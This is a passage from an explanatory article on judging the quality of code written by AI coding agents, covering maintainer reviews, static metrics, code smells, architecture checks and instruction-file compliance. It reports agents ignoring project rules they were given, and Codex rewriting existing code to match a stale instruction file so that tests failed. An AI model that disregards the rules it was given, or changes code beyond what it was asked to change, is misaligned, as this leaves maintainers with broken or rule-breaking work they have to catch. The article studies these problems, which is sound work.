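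The evidence on progress over time is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When the researchers kept only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn alone it reversed. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about the same data, questioned whether acceptance rates trended upward at all, and five models are too few to settle that.

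They are also old. The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers from 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into written criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the remaining criteria add to the score of a patch that passes them all. Tests, scripts and a language model apply the criteria, so the maintainers don't review each patch.

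Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder second version, released in October 2026. These scores aren't acceptance rates, because a patch with no blocking fault can still lose marks on style. The share of patches without a blocking fault must therefore be at least as high as the score. The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified and leave more for the agent to infer, so the scores can't be compared directly with the 33% from the maintainers' review. Still, the best models of autumn 2026 often produced patches with a fault that a maintainer had called disqualifying.

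In one of the original tasks, a blocking fault currently has no effect on what the program does. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to standard error, the channel that programs use for warnings. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file. `refund_for` had the same problem with the shop's rounding rule.

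Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has seen everyday AI contributions improve. He estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests the library receives. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes the early AI fixes as "flat-out wrong or lazy band-aids" and those of the past year as mostly about right. This is one person's experience with one library. If it holds more widely, a larger share of rejections will be for poor quality rather than functional faults.

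### What reviewers usually find

Long before agents wrote code, reviewers commented mostly on how easy code was to change. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews of C and C++ code and 371 from 23 reviews of students' Java code. About three quarters had no effect on the software's visible behaviour. They called these evolvability defects, because fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify. These defects included misleading names, missing comments, untidy layout and poor structure. Beller and colleagues (2014) later found a similar ratio, three evolvability changes to one functional change, in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two open-source projects.

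This is compatible with the many rejections for functional faults in the METR study, because Mäntylä and Lassenius counted defects and the METR study counted rejections. If a reviewer found one bug and three bad names in a patch, Mäntylä and Lassenius would record four defects, three of them about evolvability, while the METR study would record one rejection, for core functionality. Reviewers also raise many small points about code that they go on to accept, which a count of rejections leaves out.

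The older ratio may not carry over to agents, because people wrote all the code in those reviews and teams now leave much of the layout to automatic formatters. But it suggests that a project that replaced review with better tests would miss most of what its reviewers had been finding.

### How far experts agree

The 68% baseline suggests that experts differ. One set of maintainers had merged all 47 human patches, and a later set would have sent about a third of them back. Standards may have risen in between, and the later reviewers had no tests to run, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement alone. Each patch also went to only one maintainer, so the study can't show how often two would have agreed. The FrontierCode team found something similar when it audited code that projects had already merged. In 80% of the tasks in the second version of FrontierCode, the reference solution differs from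 the change that the project accepted. Cognition reports that the audits often exposed subtle edge cases in the accepted code, and in one case a security vulnerability.

*Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) provides a more direct measurement. In the study, 70 professionals rated code from nine Java projects, with 1.4 million lines in total, on overall maintainability and on several parts of it. Of these parts, understandability mattered most to the experts. The raters disagreed significantly in 17% of cases. Schnappinger and colleagues combined the ratings statistically into the most probable "true" label for each of more than 500 classes. Other researchers can use these labels to train and test automatic tools.

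The seventeen per cent disagreement is lower than one might fear, perhaps because the classes came from real projects and probably included many that almost anybody would call fine. Disagreement among experts matters most for borderline code, where maintainers would most like help.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each make three attempts at a program that works out a family tree of species from DNA. They corrected simple errors by hand so that the programs would run. DeepSeek did best on the automatic measures. Its best attempt passed five of seven tests, while no Claude attempt passed more than three, and a static-analysis tool found the fewest suspect patterns in DeepSeek's code. But when ten developers reviewed one program from each model, six chose Claude's as the one they would work on and four chose DeepSeek's.

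A fair coin would give a split at least that favourable to Claude 38% of the time, so the study doesn't show that developers prefer Claude's code. It does show that the test results didn't determine their choices. The developers agreed that the GPT-4.1 program was the worst. Nobody chose it, and reviewers criticised its chaotic structure and poor comments, although the static-analysis tool had given all nine programs top marks for maintainability. The developers split over the other two programs and disagreed sharply about whether DeepSeek's code was over-engineered.

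### Scoring other methods against experts who disagree

The accuracy reported for a static metric or an LLM judge (a language model asked to score or approve code) is usually how often it agrees with experts' verdicts. If the experts sometimes err, even a perfect method will disagree with some of those verdicts.

Suppose that each piece of code is either acceptable or not, and that every expert gets this right with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

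chance that two experts agree = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate experts give pass-or-fail verdicts, make mistakes independently and agree 80% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time. A method that was always right would then match one expert's verdicts only 89% of the time. A method that was right 90% of the time would match about 81%, slightly more than a second expert would. So a method that matches an expert 80% of the time could be poor or about as good as a person, and telling which requires knowing how often the experts agreed with each other on the same code. A method can score above 89% by learning one expert's habits, including their mistakes, but that wouldn't make it better for anyone else.

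Agreement also depends on how common each verdict is. In METR's sample, maintainers rejected about 60% of the agent patches that passed the tests, so a program that rejected all of them would have matched about 60% of the verdicts. For a sample like that, a method's accuracy needs to be well above 60% to be good evidence that it can distinguish the patches maintainers would accept from those they would reject.

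Researchers can reduce the noise in ratings by collecting several for each piece of code and using the consensus, as Schnappinger and colleagues did. Studies that do this should still report results separately for code the raters disagreed about. A tool tested only on code that experts agree about will look better than it would on the code a maintainer has to review.

Averaging expert ratings helps less when the experts disagree because they want different things. More ratings can cancel out mistakes, but not a preference for one long function over six short ones. The consensus then reflects whichever preference was more common on the panel, so a team with the other preference could adopt a tool that matches the consensus very accurately and still overrule it often.

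## Measuring design quality with static metrics

Expert ratings are expensive, and experts disagree. Static metrics, such as branch counts, produce the same result every time and can be computed for a whole codebase in minutes, so they are an obvious way to keep up with agents' output. But it is difficult to show that a given metric reflects how hard the code is to understand or change. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) cites an estimate that researchers had validated as few as twelve of the hundreds of metrics that analysis tools use.

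### How tools compute the main metrics

The simplest metric is the number of lines of code, and it turns out to be hard to beat.

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, measures branching. A tool represents a function as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each way of getting from one step to the next, and computes

cyclomatic complexity = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. In practice, a function without branches scores 1 and each `if` or loop adds 1.

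Halstead volume, from the 1970s, measures how much there is to read. It divides code into operators, such as `+` or `return`, and operands, which are names and values:

volume = total operators and operands × log₂(distinct operators and operands)

The Maintainability Index combines these. Oman and Hagemeister published it in 1992, with constants fitted to large projects at Hewlett-Packard. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, give the version that Microsoft built into its Visual Studio editor in 2011:

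index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × cyclomatic complexity − 16.2 ln(lines)) × 100 / 171)

Higher is better. Microsoft colours anything from 20 to 100 green.

SonarSource, which makes the analysis tool SonarQube, released cognitive complexity in 2017. The metric adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. A loop with an `if` inside therefore scores 3. A `switch` statement, which picks one of several cases, scores 1 however many cases it has. In an example from Muñoz Barón and colleagues, a three-way `switch` has a higher cyclomatic complexity than a loop containing an `if`, but a lower cognitive complexity.

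Coupling and cohesion describe how code is divided into classes. One common coupling measure counts the other classes that a class uses or that use it. For cohesion, Chidamber and Kemerer (1994) looked at every pair of methods in a class and asked whether the two use any of the same data fields:

lack of cohesion = pairs sharing no field − pairs sharing a field (or 0 if negative)

Suppose the shop's order class has two methods that use only the delivery address and two that use only the price. Of the six pairs of methods, four share no field and two share one, so the lack of cohesion is 4 − 2 = 2, a hint that the class could be split.

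Tools usually measure duplication as the share of lines that belong to a repeated passage. Most detectors ignore short matches, so they would miss the single line of rounding that the agent repeated in `refund_for`.

A code smell is a surface sign of a possible design problem. For example, a God Class does too much, and a method with Feature Envy uses another class's data more than its own. Kent Beck and Martin Fowler, who introduced the idea, didn't offer smells as precise criteria and left the verdict to informed intuition. Tools nevertheless turn them into rules, together with hundreds of smaller ones about unused variables or naming. SonarQube gives each violation an estimated repair time, adds these up for a file, and divides by an estimate of how long the file took to write:

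debt ratio = total repair time / (lines × 0.06 days)

A file with a ratio of up to 5% gets an A for maintainability, and one above 50% gets an E.

### A rewrite that scores better and reads worse

The shop charges 25 for delivery abroad, 15 for express delivery, nothing for domestic orders of 50 or more, and 5 otherwise. Here are two made-up versions of the function that calculates the delivery charge.

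```python
# version 1
def shipping_fee(total, country, express):
    if country != "US":
        return 25
    if express:
        return 15
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

# version 2
def shipping_fee(total, country, express):
    fees = [5, 0, 15, 15, 25, 25, 25, 25]
    return fees[4 * (country != "US") + 2 * express + (total >= 50)]
```

Both versions return the same fee for every order, provided `express` is true or false. Version 2 combines three yes-or-no answers into a number from 0 to 7 and looks up the fee at that position. It relies on Python treating "true" as 1.

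The graph of version 1 has three conditions, four return statements and an exit, which makes 8 nodes. Two edges leave each condition and one leaves each return statement, which makes 10 edges, so the cyclomatic complexity is 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. Version 2 has no branches. Its graph has two nodes and one edge, so its complexity is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1.

Tools differ over what counts as an operator. If keywords, symbols and pairs of brackets all count, the body of version 1 has 18 operators and operands, 13 of them distinct, which gives a volume of 18 × log₂ 13, or 67. Version 2 has 29, 20 of them distinct, which gives a volume of 125.

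| Metric | Version 1 | Version 2 | Which scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 8 | 3 | Version 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 1 | Version 2 |
| Cognitive complexity | 3 | 0 | Version 2 |
| Halstead volume | 67 | 125 | Version 1 |
| Maintainability Index | 67 | 75 | Version 2 |

Most programmers would rather maintain version 1. To raise the fee for delivery abroad in version 2, a developer has to work out which four entries to change. A fourth yes-or-no condition would double the list to 16 entries. Version 2 also looks better tested than it is, because a single test executes every line but checks only one of the eight cases.

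Halstead volume does get worse, but it has little influence on the Maintainability Index, which rises mostly because the function is shorter. Before scaling, the rewrite gains 15.9 points for having fewer lines and 0.7 for having fewer branches, and loses 3.3 for its greater volume.

### Metrics and understanding

Simone Scalabrino and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether static metrics capture how well developers understand code. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) recounts that 63 developers worked on code snippets while the researchers measured how long they took and how well they answered questions about the code. The researchers then checked 121 metrics, none originally designed to measure understandability, against the results and found no significant correlation for any of them. Trockman and colleagues later reanalyzed the same data and found that combinations of code features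 had a small but significant correlation with understanding.

Cognitive complexity was designed to measure how hard code is to understand. SonarSource, which created the metric, checked whether teams on 22 open-source projects fixed the code it flagged, and reported an acceptance rate of 77%. This shows that developers act on the warnings, but they might do so just to clear them. Muñoz Barón and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations, and computed the metric for every snippet. On average, its correlation was 0.54 with the time people needed, −0.29 with their ratings of how understandable the code was, and −0.13 with the correctness of their answers. People apparently took longer over complex snippets but got about as many answers right.

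A correlation of 0.54 would account for about 29% of the variation in time across snippets. But longer snippets take longer to read and usually have more branches, and the analysis didn't adjust for length. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) also objects that the Stuttgart group never compared the correlation with those of other complexity metrics. The Stuttgart study therefore can't show that cognitive complexity works better than counting lines.

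### Separating smells from file size

Maintaining a system also involves more than understanding snippets. The best direct measurement of maintenance effort comes from Norway, where four companies had each built a web-based information system in Java to the same specification. When all four systems needed changes, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six professional developers to make them, as described in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013). Each developer made two platform adjustments and added a report function, first on one system and then on another, over three to four weeks. A plug-in in their editor recorded how long they spent on each file. Together they modified 298 files, and the researchers knew which of 12 code smells each file contained before the changes.

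Once the analysis adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells was associated with significantly more effort. One of them, Refused Bequest, where a class ignores much of what it inherits, was associated with less effort. File size and the number of changes accounted for almost all the variation the model explained.

Size matters here because the files with smells were, on average, twice as long as those without. Suppose every 100 lines of code contain one smell and take ten minutes to maintain. A 500-line file will then have five smells and take 50 minutes, and smells will predict effort perfectly across the codebase. But removing all five smells would save no time if the file stayed the same length. Size is a confounder in this example because longer files have more smells and take more time to maintain, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other.

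Adjusting for the number of changes may also have hidden some real harm. If a developer has to edit a file five times instead of twice because a class is badly placed, the three extra edits are part of the smell's harm, but the adjustment removes them from the estimate. Sjøberg and colleagues included the number of changes because they took it as a sign of how well a developer had done the work. Their study is strong evidence against a large effect of smells beyond that of file size, but weaker evidence against an effect that comes from extra edits.

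In an earlier study, *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) used the same maintenance work to compare whole systems. They applied the Maintainability Index, several structural measures, two smells and size to the four systems. Which system came out best depended on the metric, and only size and low cohesion were strongly associated with greater effort. With four systems, even a strong association could easily be chance.

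There is better reason to think duplication matters, though much of it is harmless. Sjøberg and colleagues cite a study of two Java projects in which 36% of the duplicated code had to change consistently, as the shop's two copies of the rounding rule did. The rest could change independently, but a duplication percentage includes both kinds. Another study they cite found that code with inconsistently changed copies had more faults than average in Java and C# systems, but not in a COBOL system.

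Dividing a metric by the number of lines to remove the effect of size can create the opposite bias, in favor of long functions. Every function starts with a cyclomatic complexity of 1, so a two-line function with no branches scores 0.5 per line. A 50-line function with ten branches scores 11 / 50, or 0.22, and looks simpler.

### Comparing the tools with expert ratings

SonarQube's debt ratio has this bias, which made it perform badly when Borg and colleagues compared several tools with human judgement. They used 304 Java files from the dataset by Schnappinger and colleagues. At least three professionals had rated each file, and the majority considered 78% of the files maintainable. The comparison included Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene computes from 25 code smells in Java.

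All three researchers had ties to CodeScene. Tornhill founded the company and is the main developer of Code Health, Borg leads its research, and Ezzouhri was an intern there in 2024. But independent researchers had collected the ratings, and the team published its materials for others to check.

The table shows how well each method identified files that were hard to maintain. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged files that the experts considered hard to maintain. Recall is the share of all files the experts considered hard to maintain that the method flagged.

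| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Health (below 9) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Line count (above 275) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Maintainability Index (below 20) | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| SonarQube debt ratio (above 5%) | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The vendor's product did well, but its AUC only matched that of counting lines. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a list of smells gives the developer something to fix, whereas the only obvious response to a high line count is to split the file. That is a fair point about convenience, although Sjøberg's results cast doubt on how much time fixing the smells would save.

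Only 11% of the files flagged by SonarQube's grade were hard to maintain, compared with 22% of files picked at random. The grade depends on the ratio of estimated repair time to estimated writing time. In one case, SonarQube gave a D to a five-line class because of three minor violations, such as a constructor with an empty body, but the experts had no objection to the class. The estimates were 35 minutes to repair the class and 150 minutes to write it, at about half an hour per line, so the ratio was 23%. SonarQube's total repair time, before the division by lines, identified hard-to-maintain files much better, with an AUC of 0.86.

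The average individual expert scored 0.83 against the consensus, below a plain line count. The consensus seems to follow file length closely, so an exact line count can match it more consistently than one person whose ratings also include mistakes and personal taste. That doesn't make line count a better measure of design than a professional's judgment. The experts also rated files one at a time, so they had little chance to mark down code that repeated a function from elsewhere in the system.

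### Why thresholds don't transfer

The limit of 275 lines came from earlier work on the same files, so it probably suits them better than other code. Limits on metrics generally have this problem, because typical values depend on the programming language and the kind of application. A parser may need a long `switch` with a case for every symbol in a language, and a limit that makes sense for the shop's checkout code would flag it every time.

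Many thresholds also started as reasonable guesses. SonarQube reports functions with a cognitive complexity above 15, but only two of the ten experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues analysed contained any snippet above 15. They concluded that they couldn't recommend a threshold. The Maintainability Index still uses constants fitted to Hewlett-Packard's projects more than thirty years ago, and both versions of `shipping_fee` score well inside its green zone.

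A team can rank its own code instead of adopting limits set elsewhere. For example, it can look at the longest 1% of files in its codebase without deciding how long a file should be.

### What the tools find in AI-written code

Studies that run these tools on AI-written code have reached opposite conclusions. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) uses SonarQube to compare GPT-4o's solutions to Python problems from programming-contest websites with human solutions. SonarQube found far fewer bugs in GPT-4o's code, but the results on code smells were mixed. With no examples in the prompt, the odds of a smell in solutions to introductory problems were 3.57 times as high for GPT-4o as for humans. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o tended to do slightly better than the humans.

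The researchers then ran 15 solutions from each group. All the human solutions worked, compared with 53% of GPT-4o's when the prompt had no examples and 87% when it did. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on the contest data had the cleanest code by SonarQube's measures, but only 47% of its solutions worked. SonarQube's "bugs" are patterns in the source code that often cause trouble, so code can be free of them and still give the wrong answer.

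Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, found that models' Java code had 63% more smells than human reference solutions. The experiments began in 2023 and used GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex and Falcon-7B. Codex produced the most smells, 85% more than the human code. Falcon-7B, a small open model, produced the fewest, 42% more than the human code, but it was probably not the best programmer of the four.

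The choice of human code probably explains much of the conflict. People in programming contests write code quickly, to run once. One human solution in the 2025 comparison was given a "critical" issue for importing a library it never used. The Java reference solutions came from textbook authors and highly rated answers on a programming forum, both written for readers. The studies also used different rules. Paul and colleagues combined three tools whose rules cover missing documentation comments, indentation and numbers written directly into the code, so a model that skipped the comments would do badly however well it organised the program.

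Unlike the two comparisons above, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined real codebases. It covered 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) marked as coming from one of five AI assistants, in 6,299 public repositories. The researchers ran analysis tools on the files before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues, 89.3% of them smells. The most common was broad exception handling, which catches every kind of error and so tends to hide failures. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported issues were real.

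Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any of the half a million issues, at an average of 17.5 each. The assistants also removed slightly more smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748. The counting rule slightly favoured removals, because a new issue counted only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, while any issue that disappeared from the file counted as fixed. For security, the assistants introduced about 1.5 times as many issues as they fixed. Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

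Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI-written code with human-written code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a "human" sample would have included code written with AI. The study therefore shows that AI-written code adds and removes many small problems, but not whether people would have added fewer. It also excludes architectural debt and gradual design erosion, which the tools couldn't detect.

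The size of a change also affects comparisons between agents. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube on 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. Cursor's fixes introduced an average of 8.3 issues each and Codex's 0.5, but a single pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. After the researchers divided the issue counts by lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median remained higher.

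Measures of size and branching can make agents' code look much the same as people's even when agents reuse less existing code. In the clearest example, a study by Huang and colleagues, agents' new functions resembled existing ones more than people's did, but the traditional metrics barely differed. Agents added 23.8 lines per changed file and humans added 23.0. About 85% of the file changes had a complexity score of zero, and only 11 out of more than 22,000 counted as high-risk, six by humans and five by agents.

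The size of a pull request also affects the reuse measure. The measure scores a pull request by its closest match, so each added function is another chance at a high score. Part of the gap could be due to how many functions agents add, and Huang and colleagues didn't adjust for this. Reviewers' comments were more neutral or positive about agents' pull requests than about people's, so they gave no sign of a problem.

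Companies that sell code analysis have also published influential figures. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), GitClear reports a rising share of copied lines and a falling share of lines that developers moved while reorganising code. This fits the findings on reuse, but an industry-wide trend can't show which of the copied lines an AI wrote. Sonar reported that a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but its bugs were more severe, and a preprint by Sonar staff found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI-written code, but the academic studies also give reason to doubt that passing tests correlates with clean analysis reports.

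### Uses the evidence supports

Static metrics are good at finding extremes. Line count and Code Health both identified most of the files that experts disliked, with few false alarms. A team deciding which files to review can start with its longest files and those that changed most often, which it can find without buying anything.

Tracking one codebase over time is also reasonable, because the language, the application and the team's habits stay much the same from month to month. According to Liu and colleagues, He et al. (2025) did this for 807 repositories that adopted Cursor and found a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. A team doing the same should keep the tool's version and rules fixed, since an update can change the counts, and should plot total size next to every other metric. Complexity that rises along with size may only mean that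 the codebase does more, but if duplication rises faster than size after agents start work, somebody should read the duplicated code.

Individual rules can be useful even when the total score isn't. A warning about an exception handler that hides every error points to a specific line, and a developer or an agent can decide in a minute whether it matters. A total that combines such warnings with warnings about naming is a poor measure of maintainability.

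The evidence doesn't support using a score to decide whether to merge an ordinary pull request. Most changes are small and unremarkable by these measures, including some that duplicate existing code or put a rule in the wrong place. In experiments where agents build on earlier code, static metrics haven't explained which later changes fail. The evidence also doesn't support ranking agents or teams by issue counts, because the ranking can reverse when the comparison code or denominator changes. Estimated repair times are particularly unreliable for budgeting. Borg and colleagues cite several studies in which SonarQube's estimates were inaccurate and usually too high. A repair plan based on these estimates could also devote much of its time to minor fixes, such as adding bodies to empty constructors.

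## Turning conventions and design rules into checks

A team can write structural checks for its own rules and let them block a merge, as a failing test does. Static metrics can't reflect a rule that only one team follows, because they apply the same formula to every codebase.

### Comparing the intended architecture with the code

Rules about which parts of a system may depend on which others are the easiest design rules to enforce, because most dependencies are visible in the source code. A standard method comes from *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995). The paper starts from the problem that engineers' box-and-arrow sketches of a system almost never match its code.

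An engineer first lists the system's modules and the dependencies that should exist between them. The engineer then assigns source files to modules, for example everything in the `checkout` folder to a checkout module. A tool extracts the actual dependencies from the code, such as imports and function calls, groups them by module and compares them with the engineer's list. A dependency that is both on the list and in the code is called a convergence. One found only in the code is a divergence, and one found only on the list is an absence.

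Suppose the shop's `round_money` is in a pricing module and the agent put `refund_for` in a new refunds module. The comparison might come out like this:

| Dependency | On the team's list | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkout uses orders | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| checkout uses database | No | Yes | Divergence |
| refunds uses pricing | Yes | No | Absence |

The missing dependency is the refund bug, and the tool would report it a year before the rounding rule changed, but only if somebody had listed the dependency. The tool would also miss the bug if `refund_for` imported something else from pricing, because the expected dependency would then be present.

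Murphy explains in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* that an engineer can start with a rough assignment of files, refine it over several rounds, and cover only the parts of the system that matter for the task. According to the Software Practices Lab's *Reflexion Models*, a developer at Microsoft used the technique in an experimental reengineering of Excel.

Many teams now run a similar comparison in their test suites, using libraries such as ArchUnit for Java. Most of their rules are prohibitions, such as "checkout must not use the database", so they catch divergences but not absences. An old codebase may fail a new rule immediately, as happened with some of the import rules that Ghimire and Damian studied. The team can then record the existing violations as exceptions and block only new ones.

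Some dependencies don't appear in imports. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example from the instructions for Microsoft's editor VS Code, which forbid one component from writing to another's stored settings to change it. A component can break this rule without either one importing the other. Sharma's tool passes such rules to an LLM judge and treats the verdict as a warning, while its import checks can fail a change.

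### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how OpenAI used architecture checks on a codebase that agents wrote entirely. A team began an internal product in August 2025 and decided that no person would write any of its code. Over five months, the company's agent Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and linters. Three engineers, later seven, set the tasks, and the project merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which people could review but didn't have to.

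Each business area of the product has the same fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Shared services such as login reach a business area through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests reject code that breaks these rules. Other linters enforce naming rules, a standard log format and a maximum file size. The error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets them when it breaks a rule.

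The team first put all its guidance in one large context file. The file left less room for the task and the code, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents, and linters now check that those documents are up to date and linked to each other. When a written rule wasn't enough, the team turned it into code.

The checks didn't stop the code from getting worse. Codex copied patterns that were already in the repository, including poor ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down a set of principles, such as preferring shared utility packages to hand-written helpers, and scheduled agents to look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. A scan for violations of the shared-package principle might well have found the rounding in `refund_for`.

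OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Lopopolo's article also doesn't compare the project with one that had fewer rules or measure how easy the code is to change. Its most useful evidence is that the team found written guidance insufficient, even though it had good reason to trust its agents. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how coherent the architecture will remain over several years.

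### From instruction files to checks

Teams that already use context files have plenty of rules to start from. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about the code and related files in 88.7% of the repositories it covered. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a context file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

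In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined how many such instructions a program could check. They had a language model extract 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of context files, then pick out those that were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave evidence in the committed files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because nothing in the resulting code shows whether the agent ran it. By the model's count, 44% of the instructions met all three conditions, but in a sample that a researcher checked by hand, only 28% did.

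For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test cases. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of the cases and another script largely agreed with it. They accepted a script for 63% of the instructions, including 73% of the architecture rules and 48% of the security rules.

The researchers then ran the scripts on real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Only 2,053 of the instructions applied to any commit. Agents followed 54% of these every time, never followed 37%, and followed only a few some of the time. This split may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether agents follow context files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that they generally do, but looked mainly at which tools the agents used. For example, agents used the Python package tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file named it and almost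 never otherwise. Design rules may be harder to follow. Compliance with architecture rules averaged 38% in the study by Voria and colleagues, although only 40 such rules applied to any commit and the difference from other categories wasn't statistically significant.

The split between "always" and "never" is also less certain than it looks. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and when a researcher checked 94 of the scripts, only 71% did what the instruction required. The most common mistake was treating an example in an instruction as a requirement, so a script could report a violation when the agent had followed the instruction. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check.

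A check can help an agent more if the agent sees the result while it is still working. Sharma's tool, ContextCov, is built for this. It splits a context file into instructions and uses the headings above each one to determine where it applies, so "use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete rule, and Claude Code writes a program to check it. When the agent breaks a rule, it gets a message naming the rule and, where possible, the line.

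Sharma tried this on 300 tasks with an agent running GPT-5.2. With the checks, 88.3% of the final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the text. The agent also solved slightly more tasks, 57.3% against 53.0%. But the same checks gave the agent feedback and measured its compliance, so the 88.3% partly reflects the agent revising its work until they passed. People who examined a sample of the violations that the checks reported in existing code judged 83% to be genuine. A language model that reviewed the final patches against the instructions found almost no difference, with no problems in 30% of those written with the checks and 29% of those written without them.

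Improving instruction files alone has had mixed results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable effect of the file's structure on compliance. Agents may also never read a rule that their tools don't load automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents without a reminder opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

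An agent can also do damage by following outdated instructions. In an experiment by Xu and Wu, also described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex followed a stale instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and tests then failed in 17 of those. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A stale structural check is easier to notice, because it starts failing on code that the team considers correct.

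### Scoring code by how surprising it is

Many habits aren't in any file because nobody has thought of them as rules. Statistical models can find some of these by learning what usually comes next in a codebase. The simplest kind counts how often each token, meaning a name, symbol or keyword, follows the two or three tokens before it. It can then score new code:

surprise of a token = −log₂(probability that the model gave it)

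The average over a piece of code is called its cross-entropy and is measured in bits. Suppose a model of the shop's code assigns a 98% probability to a call to `round_money` wherever the code finishes calculating a price. That call would score 0.03 bits. Inline rounding, with a probability of 1%, would score 6.6 bits, and a tool could flag it for a reviewer without anyone having written a rule about rounding.

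Hindle and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, found that such models predict code much better than they predict English. The models also predicted a project's code better after learning from that project than from others, which suggests that projects have measurable local habits. Allamanis and colleagues (2014) built a tool on this idea in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*. It tries alternatives to a name or a piece of formatting and suggests a change if an alternative is much more probable under the model. The researchers used the tool to write 18 patches for five open-source projects, which accepted 14 of them.

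*Will They Like This?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) found that rejected contributions to GitHub projects were significantly less like the project's existing code than accepted ones. Style may not be the reason they were rejected. Newcomers write less typical code, and reviewers may turn down their work because it has more bugs or solves a problem nobody has.

Surprise is a poor measure of quality in some common cases. The first use of a new library is surprising even when it is a good idea, and a mistake that appears all over the codebase isn't surprising. Repeated mistakes matter more once agents write much of the code. If agents round prices inline so often that the model assigns the pattern a probability of 30%, another copy will score only 1.7 bits. A team could avoid this by training the model on carefully reviewed code, but it would have to update that collection as its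 habits changed.

### Mining rules from past reviews

Unlike surprise scores, code reviews often explain why a habit exists, because a reviewer who objects to a change usually gives a reason. Yu and colleagues, who traced the failed `distinct()` fix in Django, mined code review discussions to build their benchmark, SWE-Shield.

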